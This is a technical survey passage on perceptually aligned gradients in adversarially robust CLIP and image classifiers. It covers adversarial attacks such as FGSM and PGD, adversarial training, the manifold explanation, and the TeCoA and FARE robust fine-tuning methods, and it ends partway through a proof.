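# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust CLIP models

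## CLIP, input gradients and adversarial images

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a text. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and researchers have since used it to classify photographs, judge captions and steer programs that generate pictures. The score is a differentiable function of the image, so for any image and text one can compute how the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The input gradient is the collection of these derivatives, one for each pixel value.

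The input gradient of ordinary CLIP looks like noise to a person. Adversarial images are pictures with small alterations that cause a model to make errors. When CLIP has been trained on such images, its input gradient may show recognizable features of whatever the text names. Researchers call these gradients perceptually aligned, and first noticed them in image classifiers without a text encoder.

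### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe the widely used version called ViT-B/32. Its image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

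s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here x is the image, t the text, f the image encoder and g the text encoder. The score can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so a rise of 0.1 is large.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the cosines between all N images and all N captions in a batch. The loss is lower when the N true pairs have high cosines and the N² − N mismatched pairs have low ones. The batch size was 32,768, so the model was trained to match each image to its own caption over 32,767 others. The loss doesn't measure how the cosines change when pixels are deliberately perturbed, and the only image augmentation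 was a random square crop.

To classify an image with CLIP, one writes each class name into a prompt such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the prompts and the image, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine with that of the image. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives a confidence for each class. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled examples from the dataset. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on 1.28 million labeled examples.

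Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by using the template "A photo of a" instead of the bare class name, and by another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates. A bare name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds), and single-word captions were rare in the training data. Zero-shot CLIP was weak at some tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects and recognizing traffic signs.

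### The input gradient and gradient ascent

Once the text is fixed, the score depends only on the pixels. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, 150,528 in all, and the input gradient ∇ₓs has one entry for each value. A positive entry means that a small increase in that value raises the score. Since the gradient has the same shape as the image, one can display it as a picture.

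The formula for the cosine shows where the gradient comes from. Write û for the image's embedding scaled to length one, t̂ for the text's embedding scaled in the same way, and J for the matrix of derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixels. Then

∇ₓs = Jᵀ (t̂ − s û) / ‖f(x)‖

The bracketed term is the part of the text's direction that is missing from the image's embedding, and Jᵀ maps it back to the pixels. The text affects the gradient only through this term, so how the gradient looks to a person depends largely on J, which comes from the image encoder.

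Gradient ascent repeats a small step along the gradient:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α ∇ₓs(xₖ, t)

The step size α is a small positive number, and each step ends by clipping the pixel values to their permitted range. The starting image may be a photograph, a flat gray or random noise. If the gradient pointed toward the appearance of what the text names, enough steps would turn the starting image into a picture of it, without any network trained to generate images. With ordinary CLIP, this generally does not happen. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) found the gradients of the standard ViT-B/32 model visually meaningless, with a blocky pattern that it attributes to the division of the image into patches.

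### How a score can rise while the picture stays the same

A linear example shows how this is possible. Suppose that near a given image the score changes in proportion to each pixel value, with gᵢ as the derivative for value i. Let the values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores 256 levels, so 1/255 is the smallest change that it can record. Now shift every value by 1/255, upward where gᵢ is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift then adds to the score, and the total change is

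(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₁₅₀₅₂₈|) / 255

If the average size of a derivative is m, the score rises by about 590m. An average of 0.00017 therefore raises it by 0.1, a quarter of the range in which CLIP's cosines usually fall. A viewer would barely notice the change in the picture. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the derivatives had the same size, the typical change would be about 1.5m, nearly 400 times smaller. A score can thus barely change under random noise and still change a lot when the small shifts all follow the gradient.

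The argument goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which pointed out that the effect of such a shift grows with the number of input values while the largest change to any one of them stays fixed. The paper introduced the name "fast gradient sign method" for the one-step attack that exploits this. One test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A shift of 0.25 per pixel along the sign of the gradient raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet to a person the pattern of the shift looked unrelated to 3s and 7s. The gradient of a linear model is exact, so the pattern was unreadable because the quickest way to change the output looked like that, not because of a computational error.

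Deep networks are not linear, however, so the example does not fully describe them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption that a network behaves linearly around an input. An image and its gradient-sign counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The example still shows how many small contributions add up, but how far CLIP's own score moves has to be measured.

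*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used the fast gradient sign method to make a small change to a natural image. The result was almost identical to the original but had a much higher score for a given text under ordinary CLIP.

The other demonstration used BigGAN, a generator network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The team adjusted this code instead of altering pixels directly. They began with a code that produced a dog and changed it to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture was still a dog, with only slight changes in color. This is the more troubling of the two results because the generator confines the search to images it can produce, which rules out arbitrary pixel noise, and the search still raised the score without producing a cat.

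Liu and colleagues then started from the same point and maximized the average CLIP score over many randomly recolored, shifted, resized and partly masked copies of the picture. The dog soon became a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so the increase did not show whether the dog had become a cat. These examples use single images and do not measure how often such failures occur.

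In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, a post from the week after CLIP's release, Fort tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, on which it scored 87.37% without further training. By following the gradient toward a wrong class, he typically got CLIP to assign that class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps, with little visible change to the image. The altered images also fooled CLIP when he changed the labels. CLIP classified an image that he had pushed from "cat" to "dog" as "hound" when the choices included "kitty" and "hound". The effect was weaker but still present with indirect descriptions, such as an animal with antlers that lives in the forest. Fort took this to mean that the altered image really does look like the target class to the model. A more modest reading is that "dog" and "hound" have similar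 embeddings, so an image embedding that moves close to one will usually end up close to the other. On either reading, the change has a consistent meaning in CLIP's embedding space, but a person can't see that meaning in the image.

*CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) takes the mismatch further with single images that people cannot recognize as anything but that CLIP scores highly for many widely differing prompts. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) still found CLIP sensitive to small, imperceptible perturbations, and they used that sensitivity to detect attacks on other classifiers. People who generate images with CLIP have worked around the problem, for instance by drawing with curves instead of pixels (CLIPDraw) or by searching the latent codes of a generator (VQGAN+CLIP). Adversarial training instead tries to change the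 gradient itself.

### Radii, attacks and adversarial training

Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure. The L-infinity size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it measures the perturbation over the whole image. Shifting each of 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.52, which is why Ganz and Elad can describe an L2 radius of 1.5 as roughly a change of 1/255 per value.

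An L2 budget of 1.5 would also let an attacker move two values across their entire range and leave the rest unchanged, which an L-infinity radius of 1/255 forbids. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on images under attack, therefore means little without the norm, the radius and the attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L-infinity form as a repeated step followed by a correction:

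xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y) )

Here L is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong, θ is the model's weights, and y is the correct label. The operation Π moves the image back to the nearest point inside the permitted radius. Under an L-infinity limit, it clips the change to each pixel value separately, and under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step. With CLIP, the loss can come from zero-shot classification over a set of prompts or from the cosine between an image and its caption. An attack toward a chosen text and an attempt to generate an image from that text then both increase the same score, but only the attack has to stay within a small radius of its starting image.

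Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δ in S that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. In practice, PGD performs the inner search, and the model trains as usual on the resulting images.

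PGD only approximates the maximum loss, so the guarantee depends on how close it gets. To test this, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find a much higher loss, though isolated exceptions remain possible. Robust classification also required considerably larger networks than ordinary classification, and on CIFAR-10 the best model still classified only 46% of the images correctly under a strong PGD attack.

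Logistic regression gives a simple reason to expect this training to alter gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst-case attack of L-infinity size ε reduces the classifier's margin, the amount by which it favors the right class, by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A linear model's gradient is its weights, so this is the same sum as in the example above. Training on worst-case images penalizes this sum, which discourages having many tiny weights that do little to separate the classes but together let an attacker reduce the margin substantially.

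In a deeper network for handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and made the network's weights more localized and easier to interpret. This result is suggestive, but classifying digits is a much narrower task than matching images to arbitrary text, and penalizing the size of a gradient does not by itself ensure that the remaining gradient resembles a recognizable object, such as a dog.

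### Measuring the images

Looking at gradients is a matter of judgment, and for generated images researchers mostly rely on four automatic measures.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, pass both sets through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the mean m and the covariance matrix C of its internal features for each set:

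FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance is better, and it is zero when the generated and real images have identical feature statistics. The Inception Score, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced, uses the class probabilities from an Inception network. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. It doesn't compare the generated images with real ones, as Heusel and colleagues objected.

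CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel and colleagues define it as 2.5 times the cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, but usage varies. The CLIPScores in the thirties that Ganz and Elad report appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. To measure retrieval precision, a CLIP model picks the most likely prompt for each generated image from a list, and the score is the share of correct picks. Ganz and Elad used 100 prompts, so random guessing would score 1%.

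Both of these text measures need care here. Hessel and colleagues showed that CLIPScore agrees well with human judgments of captions, mostly for ordinary photographs. But an image made by raising a CLIP score can score well without matching the text, as with the dog that scored highly as a cat. Scoring the image with a different CLIP model from the one that guided it is a sensible but incomplete precaution, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

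The remaining questions are whether adversarial training makes CLIP's input gradients recognizable in practice, whether, if so, one can follow them from a text prompt to a picture without a generator, and how much zero-shot accuracy CLIP loses from the training.

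## Recognizable gradients in robust image classifiers

Researchers first found perceptually aligned gradients (PAG) in classifiers that predate CLIP and output one score for each class on a fixed list. Because these classifiers don't match images to text, researchers compute the input gradient from one of the class scores or from the training loss.

### The first observations

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained classifiers with and without adversarial training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". They displayed the gradient of the loss for individual images, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features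 of the object. The training radii were small, for example 4/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.314 in the L2 norm on CIFAR-10.

Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to raise the loss on test images within a much larger radius than the training attacks had used. With an ordinary network, this gave a noisy version of the same picture, but with a robust network the result often looked like a picture of another class. They judged all this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory". They also credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with the related finding that the gradients of digit and character classifiers became easier to read when training penalized the size of the gradients.

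Tsipras and colleagues explain the recognizable gradients by noting that people ignore small pixel changes too, so a network that has to ignore them must rely on features that people can see. A simple mathematical example supports the claim that robustness changes which features a classifier uses. Each input has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features that each agree with it only slightly more often than not. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can make them favor the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on such data has at most 19% robust accuracy. Training on worst-case inputs instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

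In this example, the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on one informative input, while the ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over many weak ones. Nothing in the example corresponds to visual appearance, so it explains recognizable gradients only by analogy. It does show how robustness can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited training data.

### Making images with one classifier

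Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same gradients to generate pictures. To make an image of class y, they drew a blurry starting image x₀ from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images in that class. PGD then searched for

x = the image with the lowest loss L(x, y) among those with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

The ImageNet model was a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 3, and each image was generated in 60 steps within a distance of 40 from the starting image. The method uses no generator network, but the starting image already contains the typical colors and layout of the class. An arbitrary text prompt comes with no set of class images to average into such a starting image.

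The two standard measures gave conflicting results on ImageNet. The samples had an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then the leading generator, and below the 331.9 of real training images. But their Fréchet Inception Distance was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues convincingly attribute the gap to their samples being in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer to other networks, so the samples can make the Inception classifier very confident without looking like real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore the better guide here, and by that measure the images are well behind those of a trained generator. On CIFAR-10, even the Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's, at 7.5 against 9.22.

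The classifier used to generate the ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate, so a mediocre classifier can still have usable gradients. The same procedure could fill in missing regions, turn sketches into pictures and sharpen small images, though the paper mostly shows examples of these uses. Enlarging images eightfold this way gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53, barely above the 21.30 from ordinary interpolation.

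The gradient of a robust classifier shows what the classifier relies on, which may be the background. For example, a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras under L-infinity attacks seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and following its gradient did not produce a plausible horse.

### Smoothing with noise, and small radii

Both of these studies used adversarial training, so the effect could have been peculiar to that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image:

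f̂(x) = the average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Averaging gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities after smoothing, no change with an L2 size below

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the predicted class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

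Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. They then altered images over 300 steps to raise the score of a target class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images took on clear features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, but they often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With more noise, the method tended to produce one whole object rather than parts scattered across the picture.

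The experiment shows that a network can have aligned gradients without adversarial training. It doesn't fully separate the effect of training on noisy images from that of averaging gradients over noisy copies. Using one copy per step instead of 20 made the pictures only slightly less developed, but if each step draws new noise, the 300 steps still provide some averaging. A theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) suggests that the training produces the alignment, because it derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss on images with Gaussian noise.

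Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked how much adversarial training the effect needs. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 8/255. The gradients looked aligned at every radius, and a large attack of 32/255 turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer. The accuracies of three of the models under a ten-step PGD attack were:

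| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

At a radius of 1/255, the model has recognizable gradients and loses no clean accuracy. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites this study as evidence that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true for the attack at 8/255, but at 4/255 the model was still far more robust than the ordinary one. A better summary is that the gradients become recognizable well before the model can withstand the usual attacks.

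Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how well classifiers locate birds in photographs, a measure that doesn't rely on people judging the gradients. The share of images with both the correct species and an accurate bounding box rose from 50.0% to 61.0% at the smallest training radius, but fell to 50.1% at the largest. *MAGIC* (2022) likewise used a classifier with a small training radius so that one network could both classify accurately and synthesize images, even though larger radii gave more structured gradients.

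### The off-manifold explanation

Ordinary training places few limits on a classifier's gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. It also leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, so it cannot by itself explain the noisy loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed.

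*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a fuller explanation. It assumes that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Changing the shape of a bird's beak moves an image along this surface, while adding static moves it off the surface. At each image x, the directions along the surface form the tangent space. If P is the projection onto that space, the gradient ∇f of a class score splits into an on-manifold part P∇f and an off-manifold part ∇f − P∇f.

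The argument needs two definitions. The gradient is aligned with the manifold to the extent that this ratio is small:

‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The model is off-manifold robust to the extent that this ratio is small:

average of (f(x + v) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

Here u is random Gaussian noise and v is the part of u that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For small u, the score changes by approximately ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is the noise variance times ‖∇f‖². For v, the average square is the variance times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. The variance cancels, leaving the ratio in the first definition.

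This theorem is nearly an identity. It shows that if a model responds little to off-manifold changes, its gradient lies along the manifold. It doesn't explain why robust models would respond little to those changes or why people would recognize such gradients.

The next step considers the best possible classifier, the one that knows the true distribution p(x | i) of images in each class i. Its gradient is

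∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Every gradient on the right runs along the manifold, so their combination does too. If some pixels, such as the background, carry no information about the class, they contribute the same vector d for every class. Since the probabilities p(j | x) sum to one, the total contribution of these pixels is d − d = 0. The best classifier's gradient therefore involves only the parts of the image that bear on the class, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They hypothesize that people find gradients recognizable exactly when the gradients lie on the manifold of this signal.

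Robust training should bring a network closer to this ideal because it penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions, while the training images all lie on the manifold. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing it there raises the classification loss, but training can reduce off-manifold sensitivity without raising this loss. For example, a penalty of λ‖∇f‖² on the gradient splits into an on-manifold term and an off-manifold term, and only reducing the first conflicts with accuracy. Off-manifold sensitivity should therefore fall first.

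To test this, the team trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, which compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gradient in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length outside the estimated tangent space.

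The results followed the predicted order. With little or no robust training, random changes off the manifold altered the output more than changes of equal size along it. As the weight on robustness increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and can estimate the direction in which an image becomes more probable. As robust training got stronger, the similarity first rose and then fell, and the same happened on small ImageNet images. If the pattern carries over to CLIP, too large a training radius would make the gradients worse as well as lowering accuracy.

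In another test, the team placed the letter "A" next to each handwritten digit as a distractor. Both the ordinary and the robust classifier were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust one.

These experiments make the account plausible but don't prove it. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training yields off-manifold robustness. The claim about human recognition is based on a correlation. The split into signal and distractor also breaks down when the classes are many and varied, because the background then often carries information about the class too. This problem likely applies to CLIP, which accepts any text.

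*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct private training images from a classifier. More adversarially robust models generally had more recognizable gradients in these attacks, and the paper offers the manifold account as a possible reason. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a measure of image distance on robust networks, assuming without testing that their gradients follow the manifold.

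*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a less favorable result. It compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. The overlap increased with robustness, but even for the most robust models it was only slightly above a random baseline. This suggests that a robust classifier can assign a class to many inputs that look nothing like natural images, which matters for image synthesis because synthesis may start far from any photograph. The result does not refute Srinivas and colleagues, who measured the response to small changes around real images.

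### Does alignment produce robustness?

If robust training yields aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might yield robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this converse with a loss that uses only unaltered training images:

L = L_CE(f(x), y) + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t)) ]

L_CE is the usual classification loss, fₜ is the score for class t, and the sum runs over all classes. The second term is small when the gradient of each class score points in the same direction as a reference gradient g(x, t). The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

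No one knows the correct reference gradient, so the team tried several. The simplest ones point from the image toward a representative of class t, such as the average of all the training images in that class. For the most complex ones, the team took a diffusion model's estimate for images of class t and subtracted its estimate for images in general, which leaves the direction that makes the image more typical of that class.

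The table gives results for ResNet-18 classifiers. Each cell lists clean accuracy, accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5 and accuracy under L-infinity attacks, all in percent. The L-infinity radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for STL, which has only 5,000 training images. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL |
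|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4 / 47.3 / 11.2 | 58.9 / 19.9 / 2.8 | 70.7 / 58.9 / 33.7 |
| Aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.6 / 55.4 / 24.0 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 / 60.8 / 19.6 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5 / 56.6 / 37.6 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 |

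On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, alignment with diffusion gradients raised accuracy under L2 attacks from 2.4% to 25.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.2% to 57.4%. Increasing λ made the gradients more recognizable and the CIFAR-10 model more robust. Adding the alignment term to two adversarial training methods raised their robust accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

A classifier can thus become substantially robust without being trained on attacked images. The large advantage over adversarial training on STL is probably due partly to the small dataset, since adversarial training needs a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained with L2 adversarial training was still more robust to the L2 attack, and its clean accuracy was 8 points higher.

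It is less clear whether recognizability itself causes the robustness. Aligning all the gradients with smooth, consistent directions may make the classifier less sensitive to pixel noise even if people cannot recognize those directions. Ganz and colleagues compare their models with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. A comparison with models aligned to equally smooth but meaningless gradients would help separate the two explanations. Recognizable gradients are evidence of some robustness, but they do not indicate how large an attack the model can withstand. The classifier that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255 had recognizable gradients but only 4.53% accuracy at 8/255.

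### How to measure alignment

In most of this work, researchers inspect gradients by eye in two ways. They display a single gradient and look for features of the object, or they change the image along its gradient for many steps and look at the resulting picture. Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers have used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for both. The two methods can give different answers. A single gradient may trace the outline of the object already in the image without showing how to turn it into something else, and many small steps may produce a recognizable picture even when each gradient is hard to read.

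Judging gradients by eye also depends on which examples the researchers show, how they rescale the gradient for display and whether the viewer knows the target class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, cautioned that claims of human alignment in robust vision models rested mostly on visualizations of this kind. Ganz and colleagues, who also judged alignment by eye, note that there is no accepted metric for it and that an image can change in countless ways to look more like a given class.

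Scoring a gradient by its similarity to a reference gradient gives a number, but any flaw in the reference affects the score. A gradient that changes the image in a different but equally recognizable way would also score poorly. Srinivas and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate a neural network. LPIPS agrees well with human judgments of similarity between photographs, but that agreement may not hold for gradients. They also chose the diffusion model's noise level to make its reference gradients look as good as possible. Making this choice before comparing any classifiers limits bias, but the score still depends on a visual judgment.

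Asking people is the most direct approach, though the most thorough recent study to do so tested classification rather than gradients. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used BigGAN to make 1,008 images to which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

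The experiment's design partly explains the near-chance agreement. Whenever two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the participant, so the average across classifiers has to be close to 50%. It is more informative that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

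Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues that bears more directly on gradients, because it altered pixels directly by gradient descent. People tended to agree with the robust classifier when the images made it disagree with an ordinary one, but they often could not recognize anything in images that made two robust classifiers disagree. Following a robust classifier's gradient can therefore still produce a meaningless picture, at least when the goal is to make two models disagree.

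## TeCoA and FARE: two ways to make CLIP robust

Adversarial training needs a loss for the attack to increase. The classification loss is the natural choice for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but CLIP accepts any text, so training it this way requires deciding what counts as an error. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng et al., 2022) introduces TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which penalizes the model when an attacked image no longer matches the name of its class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) introduces FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which uses no labels or text and penalizes any movement of an image's embedding away from its original position.

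Both methods fine-tune CLIP, meaning they train the finished model a little further on a smaller dataset. They change only the image encoder. Because the text encoder stays the same, the model can still classify images with any list of prompts.

### The TeCoA loss

The usual way to make an image encoder robust is to attach an output layer with one score per class and train the whole network on attacked images. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defenses for CLIP, this destroys the model's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image and text embeddings. TeCoA keeps that match by using the text embeddings of the class names as training targets.

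Before training, the text encoder embeds a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the K classes, 1,000 in the case of ImageNet. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images x with their class labels y.
2. For each image, use PGD to search for the altered image z with the highest loss, within an L-infinity distance ε of x.
3. Adjust the weights of the image encoder to lower the loss on the altered images.

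The loss is the cross-entropy of CLIP's zero-shot classification:

L_TeCoA(z, y) = −log [ exp(s(z, t_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, tₖ)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity from CLIP's match score, tₖ is the prompt for class k, and t_y is the prompt for the correct class. The loss is low when the altered image is much closer to the correct prompt than to the other K − 1 prompts. This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with fixed text embeddings in place of the classifier's last layer.

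The temperature τ is a small positive number that spreads the scores out. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) include it when they write out the loss in *TIMA*, while Schlarmann and colleagues leave it out. It has a large effect in practice because CLIP's cosines lie close together. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own class name and 0.15 with each of the other 999. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1% without a temperature and 99.97% with τ = 0.01.

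Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It worked better than fine-tuning when the training loss did not use text, but fine-tuning worked better when it did.

### The FARE loss

FARE keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, written f₀ here, beside the encoder f that it trains. Each step needs only images:

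1. Take a batch of images x and compute their original embeddings f₀(x).
2. For each image, use PGD to search for the altered image z whose embedding f(z) is farthest from f₀(x), again within an L-infinity distance ε of x.
3. Adjust the weights of f to reduce the squared distance.

The loss for one image is therefore

L_FARE(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

At the start of training, f and f₀ are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at z = x. PGD therefore has to start from a slightly altered image, since it has no gradient to follow at x.

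The unaltered image x is itself one of the permitted choices of z. The loss is therefore at least ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖², and a low loss keeps both the clean and the attacked embedding near the original one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves the match scores. If s₀ is the score under the original encoder, then for every text t

|s(x, t) − s₀(x, t)| ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

To prove the bound, we scale both image embeddings to length one. Each score is then the dot product of a scaled embedding with the same unit text vector, so the scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the scaled embeddings. To bound this distance, we first divide both original embeddings by ‖f₀(x)‖, which leaves them ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖ apart. Rescaling f(x) to length one then adds at most the same amount, because the lengths of the original embeddings differ by at most ‖f(x) −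 f₀(x)‖.

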